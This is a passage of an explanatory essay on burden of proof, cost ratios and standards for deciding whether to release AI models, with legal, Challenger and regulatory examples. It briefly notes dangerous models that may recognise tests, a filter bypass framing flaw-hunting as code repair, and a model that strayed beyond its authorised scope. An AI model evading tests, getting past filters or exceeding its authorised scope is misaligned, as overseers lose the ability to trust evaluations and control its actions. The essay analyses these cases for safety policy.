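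The expert's hundred attempts within one campaign count as one trial, because each depends on the ones before. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first expert tried.

The only way to know that a campaign catches 90% of dangerous models is to try it on models known to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models for comparison but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Suppose a red team tries its campaign on 20 such models and breaks them all. The exact form of the rule of three, which is better for so few trials, gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of dangerous models that the campaign misses. Three campaigns that fail to break a model would still be enough to justify releasing it if their errors were independent.

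But the 14% could all be models that resist every campaign, perhaps because they recognise tests, in which case repeating the campaign would not reveal them. To show that such models make up less than 1% of dangerous ones, the red team would have to break about 300 dangerous models in a row, and those models would have to resemble the ones it is worried about.

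## Who must prove safety when the evidence falls short

When no affordable test can show whether a system is safe or dangerous, the decision often depends on who had to prove what. The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short of the standard of proof. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, explains that the standard determines when a judge counts as undecided, and the burden determines who then wins.

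Suppose the safety board starts from even odds that a system is dangerous, and whichever side has the burden of proof must establish its case at odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. If the manufacturer must prove safety, the board holds back every system with more than a 9% probability of danger. If inspectors must prove danger, the board holds back only systems above 91%, so the outcome for any system between 9% and 91% depends only on which side has the burden.

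| Distance between the bell curves | Systems for which the burden decides |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 54% |
| 1 standard deviation | 96% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | almost 100% |

Moving the burden of proof has the same effect as changing the cost ratio L. Making the manufacturer prove safety at 91% is equivalent to setting L to 10, and making inspectors prove danger at 91% is equivalent to setting L to 1/10. At a 50% standard, the burden would matter only if safety and danger were equally likely.

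### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA's procedures put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, and contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, described how this process failed.

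On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature could fall to 18°F overnight. The forecast at launch was about 26°F. The engineer Robert Ebeling recalled that this was "way below our data base". Thiokol first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, but its managers reversed the advice during a conference call that evening, although their engineers still objected. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified that he and his colleagues had in effect been told to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove that a launch was safe.

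The engineers could not prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. They had seen hot gas leak past O-rings on earlier flights, but none of those flights had launched anywhere near 26°F. For the same reason, nobody could prove that the launch was safe. Under the usual rule, which required proof of safety, the missing data would have stopped the launch.

The burden of proof belonged in its usual place, with those who wanted to launch, because a disaster would be far worse than a delay. If losing the shuttle and its crew was even 1,000 times as bad as waiting for warmer weather, NASA should have waited at any probability of disaster above 0.1%. None of the 24 earlier shuttle flights had ended in disaster, but that was too few flights to show the risk was so low. By the rule of three, they give a 95% upper bound of about 12%.

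The reversed burden was not the only failure. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's original advice, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA had also grown used to the damage, and the Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected that damage the designers had not expected was a warning, and that surviving it before did not guarantee surviving it again. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating AI, quotes him to argue that developers need to understand their systems as well as test them.

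### Letting the standard vary with the hazard

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug must first convince a regulator that the reactor or drug is safe enough. In an ordinary lawsuit over a product already on sale, the injured person must prove that the product caused the harm.

The burden of proof affects whether companies have a reason to test their products. Suppose an untested chemical has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a regulator must show at least a 50% chance of danger to block it, the manufacturer can sell the chemical without testing it, and a test could only weaken its position. If the manufacturer must instead show a 99% chance that the chemical is safe, it has to pay for a test before selling it. The manufacturer usually knows the chemical best, so it can often test more cheaply than anyone else. But if a safe, useful product has a small market, it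 may never earn enough to cover the cost of testing, so nobody will learn that it is safe.

Page argues that the standard of proof should vary with the hazard to minimise expected cost. He imagines a woman who takes a drug for nausea during pregnancy, has a child born without arms, and sues the manufacturer for $1 million. Between the two of them, a wrong verdict costs the same whichever side it favours, as in other suits for money. But manufacturers of similar drugs will also use the verdict to decide whether to sell them. If the drug causes birth defects, it injures 1,000 children, at a cost of $1 billion. The nausea relief it provides is worth $300 million. Driving a safe drug off the market costs $300 million, while leaving a harmful one on sale costs $700 million, the harm minus the relief. L, the ratio of the second cost to the first, is 7/3, so the court should find the manufacturer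 liable if the probability that the drug causes birth defects is above 30%.

Page then imagines 1,000 such cases, with a 10% probability of harm in 300, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. His costs give the following totals.

| Find liability above | False positives | False negatives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |
| 30% | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |

The lower standard leads to 100 more mistakes but costs $50 billion less.

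Judges can also go wrong by accepting one side's estimate instead of weighing both. If the plaintiff's experts put the probability at 80%, the manufacturer's put it at 20%, and the judge finds the manufacturer's slightly more convincing, her own estimate should be about 45%, which is enough for liability. If she accepts the 20%, the manufacturer wins. Page accuses the appeal court in *Reserve Mining* of a similar mistake. The court complained that the trial court had resolved every doubt in the plaintiffs' favour, then resolved every doubt in the defendant's favour itself.

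For rare disasters, even a "more likely than not" test can be too lax. Suppose officials think it 60% likely that a product carries a 1% risk of disaster and 40% likely that it carries a 10% risk, and that a ban is justified if the risk exceeds 3%. The average risk is 4.6%, so they should ban it. But under a "more likely than not" test the product stays on sale, because there is only a 40% chance that the risk exceeds 3%. Page recognises that his standard would be cumbersome for courts. Legislators could apply it more easily by setting different thresholds for broad classes of product.

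### Precaution and innovation

The precautionary principle has more than 20 definitions, which differ greatly in strictness. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares it with the newer, competing innovation principle, which industry groups have promoted in the European Union since 2013.

| Principle | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Do not put off cost-effective protection just because the science is uncertain | Ban a risky activity until science shows that it will do no harm |
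| Innovation | Take full account of how new rules would affect innovation | Allow new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm |

The weak precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration and does not mention the burden of proof. Kaivanto interprets it to mean that regulators should act even on weak evidence if missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm. In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists signed a strong form at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not mention costs. The version in the table, from the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder's 2002 testimony to a US Senate committee, is stricter still because, taken literally, it requires certainty.

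Kaivanto argues that the weak forms are compatible because both ask regulators to consider the costs of both errors. The best rule blocks everything when L is very high and the evidence is poor, and allows everything when L is very low. For values in between, he recommends waiting and monitoring, though waiting helps only if someone is gathering better evidence.

The strong forms conflict, he argues, because they rest on "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything. Measuring a juror's values with gambles assumes that she would find some gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as an outcome in the middle. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest chance of losing a species, whatever the gain, violates that assumption and in effect makes L infinite. Someone who would accept no loss of innovation makes L zero, and no evidence could lead these two people to agree.

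The argument about the weak forms is correct, but it leads to less agreement than it seems to. Suppose two regulators accept it, but one sets L at 40 and the other at 60. If 2% of systems are dangerous, their best cutoffs hold back the following shares of safe systems.

| Distance between the curves | L = 40 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 14% | 18% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 13% | 82% |
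| 0.02 standard deviations | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The regulators nearly agree when the evidence is good, but when there is almost none, one allows everything and the other bans everything, although neither has an extreme view of the costs. Kaivanto recognises that weak evidence can polarise people in this way and that interest groups will dispute the costs.

He also makes the strong forms look harder to reconcile than they are. A rule that puts the burden on the developer needs infinite costs only if it demands certainty. If the developer must prove safety at 99%, L is 99. A "compelling case" for banning a technology might mean a 90% probability of serious harm, which implies an L of 1/9. Supporters of these two rules disagree enormously about L, but it is a ratio of costs, which they can estimate and argue about.

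### When restrictions are dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle is inconsistent, because restrictions can also cause harm. Kaivanto and Kwon trace the same objection to earlier work by John Graham and Frank Cross. For example, when governments phased out the refrigerants that were damaging the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to chemicals that did much less damage. But some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A rule that forbids any activity that might cause serious harm may forbid both the old chemical and its replacement.

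The threshold formula can include these risks. The board gained 1,000 units by holding back a dangerous braking system and lost 10 by holding back a safe one. If the old brakes that stay in service do 50 units of harm in either case, the gain falls to 950, the loss rises to 60, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 6%. The board should then release an untested system with a 2% probability of danger, which it would previously have held back.

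Defenders of strong precaution reply that some harms are ruinous, meaning nobody can recover from them. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin once will probably survive, but someone who takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. The loss from ruin also includes every opportunity that would have followed. This is a good reason to set L very high and to judge a series of risks together, but not to make L infinite, because restrictions can also carry some small chance of ruin. A ban on a technology might stop people from preventing a pandemic, and a regulator who treated every chance of ruin as infinitely bad could then justify neither the ban nor the technology.

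Irreversibility is a narrower reason for caution. Kaivanto cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that leaving wilderness undeveloped has an extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth. They can still develop it after learning that, but they cannot restore it once it is developed. A regulator should count the loss of this "option value" as part of the cost of wrongly allowing something that cannot be undone.

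But restrictions may also be hard to undo. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that laws meant to make AI models themselves safe, rather than to control their use, could concentrate power so severely that they destroy society, and that their effects may be permanent. Suppose a temporary restriction costs 10 units if the system is safe, and there is a 5% chance that it becomes permanent and costs another 400. Its expected cost is then 30 units. If a wrongful release still costs 1,000, the threshold for restricting rises from 1% to 2.9%. Irreversibility therefore favours restriction only to the extent that a restriction is easier to undo than a release. That is plausible for a short delay with a fixed end date, but much less so for a law that gives a few companies permanent control of a technology.

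### Making AI developers show that their systems are safe

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities sometimes treat a model as safe if they find nothing wrong. *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), a post on a forum about AI risk, objects to this. It argues that developers should supply evidence that their models are safe, as drug companies do, and that a government body should review it. One of Akash's worries was that a small team of outside testers would otherwise have to find every danger before release. The previous section's calculations support him, since a clean test provides little evidence about rare failures.

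Critics on the forum replied that nobody knew how to prove a model safe, so a literal demand for proof would ban AI development. If officials applied the rule less literally, they might accept thousands of pages of documentation that only a large company could produce, or ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur. Another commenter feared that strict rules would stop a responsible developer and let a careless one release first, which is a real drawback if the rules don't bind both.

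Akash suggested proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, but acknowledged that researchers did not yet know what evidence would meet that standard. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that this has to be settled first, because checking a model's safety is meaningless until someone has set a standard for a particular use.

*Affirmative safety* proposes such a standard. Regulators would list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and developers of high-risk AI would have to show that they stayed below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for losing control of AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. Developers could use evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. In one proposed test of internal evidence, they would have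 to distinguish deceptive models from honest ones that gave identical answers.

Stating the demand for proof as a number makes it easier to debate. If wrongly blocking a model costs $1 billion, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that the catastrophe would cost about $100 trillion. If blocking it costs $100 billion, the same catastrophe justifies a looser limit of about 1 in 1,000. The limit also needs a unit, such as per model or per year, which the paper does not give. If companies release 20 models a year, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per model adds up to about 0.2% over ten years.

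Stating a standard answers the objection that developers would need certainty, but the standard may still amount to a ban. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials for a global catastrophe. The safety case would have to rest mainly on understanding the model, and *Affirmative safety* conceded in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a case. If the harm from each kind of error justifies the limit and no developer can meet it, holding the model back is the right decision. If the limit is stricter than those harms justify, regulators should loosen it.

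The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also wrote, in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), that companies should be responsible for proving that their AI systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner". Performing as claimed is a weak standard on its own, because a company can meet it by claiming very little.

Some proposals would have governments set safety outcomes and license private organisations to judge whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers choose their own checkers creates a conflict of interest, because the checkers compete for their business. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk. This should work well for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe that would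 cost more than the insurer owns.

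## Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release

The companies that build AI models mostly decide for themselves whether the models are safe to release, though insurers or public regulators may one day make that judgment. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. In setting those rules, a company also chooses a cost ratio L, whether or not it writes one down.

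### What each error costs, and who pays

| Error | Cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unsafe model | Deaths and damage from cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI acting outside human control | The public |
| | Lawsuits, lost trust and stricter rules | The developer and its rivals |
| Holding back a safe model | Lost sales | The developer |
| | Lost help with medicine, research and everyday work | People who would have used it |
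| | Security flaws that defenders find later | Hospitals, banks and anyone who uses their software |
| | Ground lost to less careful rivals | The public, if those rivals build more dangerous models |

Losing defensive uses matters most for models that are good at hacking, because the skill that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network also helps the hospital find the weakness first. Lehane cites a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to repair important systems before attackers have anything as good. Delaying a release during that window does more harm than the same delay later.

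A developer's cost ratio can be higher or lower than the public's. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, and holding back a safe one would cost the public $1 billion. The public's cost ratio, L, is 100, so the threshold for holding the model back is a 1% probability of danger. The developer might be able to pay only $20 billion of the damage before going bankrupt, while holding back a safe model would cost it $2 billion in profits, much of which its rivals would earn instead. Its L is 10, so its threshold is 9%. If the model has a 3% probability of being dangerous, releasing it would, on average, benefit the developer at the public's expense.

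Now suppose the model is so useful to hospitals and banks that holding it back would cost the public $10 billion, but the developer would earn only $200 million from it. The public's L falls to 10 and the developer's rises to 100, so the developer will be too cautious.

Holding back a dangerous model prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. If the chance of that is 80%, holding back prevents only a fifth of the expected harm, so L falls from 100 to 20 and the threshold rises from 1% to almost 5%. This arithmetic is correct for one company acting alone, but every company can use it to justify a higher threshold. If a rule bound them all, holding back would prevent the whole harm and L would return to 100, so a company has good reason to ask for regulation that it would not impose on itself.

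### Three cost ratios

Suppose one model has a 5% probability of being dangerous and another has a 0.5% probability. The last column uses the red-team campaigns described earlier, in which an expert's failure to break a model divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine.

| L | Hold back above | Model at 5% | Model at 0.5% | Failed campaigns needed to clear the 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
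| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release | None |
| 100 | 1.0% | Hold back | Release | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Hold back | Hold back | 3 |

If delaying a safe model costs $1 billion, an L of 10 fits a model whose misuse might do $10 billion of damage, perhaps through fraud and ransomware. An L of 10,000 means $10 trillion of damage, the scale of a severe pandemic. At that ratio, three failed campaigns are enough only if their errors are independent. They would not be independent if some dangerous models recognised every test as a test.

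People who are unsure of L should average the possible harms, weighted by their probability, rather than the thresholds. Someone who thinks an unsafe release has a 90% chance of doing $100 billion of harm and a 10% chance of doing $10 trillion expects about $1.1 trillion of harm. Her L is about 1,090, which is much closer to the ratio for the unlikely pandemic than the 100 she would get from the likely harm alone. Two people who agree about the likely harm can therefore still disagree about release because one gives more weight to the extreme case.

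### When a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Developers define capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. They rarely estimate the probability that a model will cause a disaster. Since tests can miss a capability, the important choice is how to handle unclear results.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections make it harder to use a model for catastrophic harm and harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the relevant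 threshold. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections when its latest model at the time did not yet need them.

OpenAI follows a similar rule. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In February 2026 it applied the rule to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

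In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cyber risk level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests.

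The "cannot rule out" rule sets a low threshold for a finding of danger. That is sensible because the finding triggers safeguards, which cost much less than withholding the model. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if released openly, and safeguards would prevent 90% of it at a cost of 1 unit in extra computing and refused requests. Holding the model back would cost 20 units. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are

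1,000 × p for open release,

100 × p + 1 for release with safeguards,

20 for holding it back.

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.1% and 19%. Without them, the developer would have to hold the model back whenever p exceeded 2%. Having safeguards as an option therefore lowers the threshold for taking any precaution from 2% to about 0.1%, and raises the threshold for withholding the model from 2% to about 19%.

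OpenAI uses the same default internally, on a smaller scale. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company halts a process that triggered a security alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Stopping one process causes little disruption, so many false alarms are tolerable. The monitoring itself is a greater burden, adding about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

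Nobody can be certain that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, and the rule doesn't set a probability low enough to count as ruling it out. A developer who acts on a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and one who acts on a 0.1% chance could both describe their policy in the same words. OpenAI uses quick tests that can show that a model is below a threshold, and sends models that score highly on them to human experts and outside testers. This process depends heavily on how often the quick tests clear a model that is above the threshold, but the framework sets no tolerated rate for that error.

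The resulting label can also mislead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but according to the system card, the company only could not rule out that the model had reached that level. A bank deciding how urgently to improve its defences would learn more from a probability than from the label.

### Request filters and the return of Fable 5

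Many of the safeguards are programs, called request filters, that check what users ask and what the model answers. They replace one decision about the whole model with millions of decisions about individual requests. As with the flagged brakes, most of the requests even a good filter blocks can be harmless, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
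|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95 | 10,000 |
| Wide filter | 99 | 50,000 |

About 99% of the requests that the narrow filter blocks are harmless. Widening the filter stops four more harmful requests and 40,000 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if letting through a harmful request is at least 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of a request for instructions for a biological weapon, but it is hardly true of a request to explain a common software bug.

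Anthropic reduced the harm from false positives when it released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model, in June 2026. According to Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered questions about cybersecurity, biology and several other sensitive subjects. This meant that a student with an innocent question about one of these subjects still got an answer.

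But Amazon found a way around the filter by presenting a search for security flaws as a request to repair code. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* explains. An official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems.

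Fable 5 returned after about three weeks. Techzine reports that Anthropic widened the safety margin in its filters so far that they now block some clearly harmless uses, and that the company expected users to be frustrated. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download.

The three-option calculation shows how the government and Anthropic could disagree about release even if both thought there was a 10% chance that Fable 5 was dangerous. If the filters prevent 90% of the harm, release costs 11 units and withdrawal costs 20, so release is better. If the bypass leaves the filters preventing only half of the harm, release costs 51 units and withdrawal is better. But if attackers could already do 90% of that harm with other models, only the remaining tenth counts against Fable 5, and release costs 6 units even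 with the weakened filters. This would favour Anthropic if Techzine is right about Kimi, though a weaker model that finds the same few flaws as Fable 5 may not be as useful in a real attack.

### Releasing to a chosen few

Companies can also release the full model to a small group. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. In September, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on similar terms and withheld it from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

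Restricted release works well when a few organisations can do most of the defensive work the model is useful for. If a hundred software companies and banks could get 60% of the defensive benefit with 1% of the misuse risk, restricted release would be far better than a ban. It works less well when the useful work is spread among millions of people. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request, the company worried about the developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners left out. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman also disliked the government "picking the customers".

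A developer also learns less about misuse from a restricted release than a railway learns about its brakes from introducing them in stages. Vetted banks can discover that a model is unreliable, but they will not attack its filters as criminals would. A year without an incident among them is therefore only weak evidence of what would happen after a public release.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

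A risk threshold sets how probable a given harm may be. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts risk thresholds with the capability thresholds that AI companies use, which describe something a model can do without specifying how much risk follows from it.

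Koessler and colleagues recommend using the two together, with the risk threshold helping to determine where the capability threshold should be. Suppose a government accepts at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an AI model will help someone carry out a biological attack. It estimates that 50 groups try each year and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. If the model multiplies that chance by u, the added risk is

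50 × 0.000001 × (u − 1).

This reaches the limit when u is 3. The developer could therefore test whether the model triples novices' success rate at a safe laboratory task that resembles making a weapon, and add safeguards if it does. If safeguards stopped 90% of attempts to get the model's help, the model could multiply the chance of success by 21 before reaching the same limit.

An explicit limit on risk lets developers and regulators spend similar amounts to avert similar risks, and makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. It also lets developers replace a safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

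The weakness of this method is that its estimates are uncertain. If 500 groups make an attempt each year instead of 50, the limit on u falls from 3 to 1.2, and nobody knows whether 50 or 500 is closer to the truth. A company that wants to release its model can also choose the estimate that favors release. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve. This is reasonable if companies publish the risk estimates behind their capability thresholds. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a threshold reflects a limit on risk or merely the point at which safeguards become affordable.

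Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, think that companies should already publish such numbers. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the policies that five developers had in force or in draft by early 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. Most treated a model's test score as its true ability, although people may later get better performance from the same model. The policies also listed foreseeable dangers without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has foreseen. Anthropic, for example, recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left this risk out of its commitments because it did not understand it well enough.

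A policy that covers only listed dangers can change the decision on whether to release a model. Suppose a developer keeps the probability of each of four listed dangers to 0.1%, and thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster from something not on its list. The total is about 1.4%, which is above the threshold for an L of 100, and most of it comes from the unlisted danger.

A developer can reply that any figure for unknown dangers is a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but point out that established industries such as spaceflight publish uncertain estimates and revise them. They are right that leaving a danger out amounts to estimating it at zero. But the guesses could easily range from 0.1% to 10%, and with L at 100 those two figures lead to opposite decisions about release. Publishing the guesses would show outsiders where the disagreement is, but would not resolve it.

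The criticism of test scores is now partly out of date. OpenAI's framework treats a one-time test result as the minimum a model can do, and in May 2025 Anthropic put the burden of proof on those who thought Opus 4 was below the threshold. Better tests do not address Collman and colleagues' other argument, that companies have a strong incentive to avoid honest estimates because a high one would frighten investors and attract regulators.

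Levy and Perl want a public authority, rather than companies, to set the tolerated failure probability and define the conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then test whether a system met that limit. They note that none of the major AI laws and frameworks they reviewed gives a number for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to choose one. Separating the choice of limit from the testing makes sense because, as Neyman and Pearson explained in 1933, we can use mathematics to control the errors but not to decide how bad they are.

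The test that Levy and Perl propose is less suited to chatbots. It makes small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and estimates how often they cause a wrong classification. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, its estimates were within 1% of it. The test could help to certify a car's braking software. But it measures only accidental errors, and AI developers' biggest worries include hackers and terrorists who search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. It would not have caught the request that got past Fable 5's filter.

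### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write a safety case before each major decision and that an independent reviewer check it. Everyone starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against release.

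One sketch of a safety case for a present-day chatbot has four parts. The objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, so it could not cause such an event even if it or its users tried. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion about which abilities matter, and reports by outside testers who attacked the model. The scope describes who can use the model and allows for one year of expected improvements in how people use it. If users improve more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

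A safety case has an advantage over a checklist because the developer must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. A company whose model has passed all its tests must still argue that passing them makes a disaster unlikely, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. Developers can also use whatever evidence suits a new kind of model, without waiting for regulators to rewrite a list of approved tests.

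The sample objective also shows how easily a threshold can be too strict. A threshold of 1 in 10 million implies an L of about 10 million. If blocking a useful model for a year costs $1 billion, the average event covered by the limit would have to do $10 quadrillion of harm to justify it, which is equivalent to a billion deaths at $10 million per life. The limit therefore makes sense for an event close to the end of civilisation, but not for an attack that kills a few thousand people. Buhl and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and a real safety case would need separate limits for disasters of different sizes.

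*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and update it until the system is retired, so it influences what they build. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that is already finished. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. It warns of "paper safety", in which a document is used to approve a decision the company has already made.

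Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments themselves. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with test evidence alone, and includes no argument that this evidence is sufficient. Buhl and colleagues had justified safety cases partly by their use in established industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that those industries' experience provides no support if AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

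This objection is persuasive because test results alone can establish little about rare failures. A developer who removed information about dangerous viruses from the training data, and can show that the model never learned it, has better evidence than one who only counted refusals. But starting earlier does not give developers the knowledge they lack. Engine designers understand how metal cracks, while Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable AI. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, though most practitioners think they do. For now, a safety case may be most useful when it fails, because the company then learns exactly which claim it cannot support.

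### Decisions to hold back or go ahead

Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause if a model needed protections that the company could not provide, and to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that the March 2025 version kept the commitment to pause but dropped the financial planning. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause as well. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

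The change follows from the calculation about rivals. If a competitor will soon release something just as dangerous, pausing prevents little harm and hurts the company greatly. But the old pledge was also valuable because competitors and legislators could rely on it, which this calculation leaves out. A promise to pause only when ahead gives a rival no reason to slow down, and a company under pressure can always decide that its lead is too small to require a pause.

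OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Request filters screen users, so they are a poor remedy for a danger that comes from what the model does on its own during a legitimate task.

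On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, although his company no longer had a binding pledge. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

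Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejected a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

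Outsiders cannot tell whether these decisions were right. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a false positive if the model would have been harmless, and no record will ever show the benefits that users missed. Releasing GPT-6 Astra was a false negative if that model is dangerous, and the harm may take months to appear. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, who have some of the best information, have questioned whether their companies can safely release their most capable unreleased models, according to an Axios report that Business Standard summarises. A company could let others check its judgement later by publishing its estimated probability of danger with each decision, including decisions not to release.

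### Who can block a release

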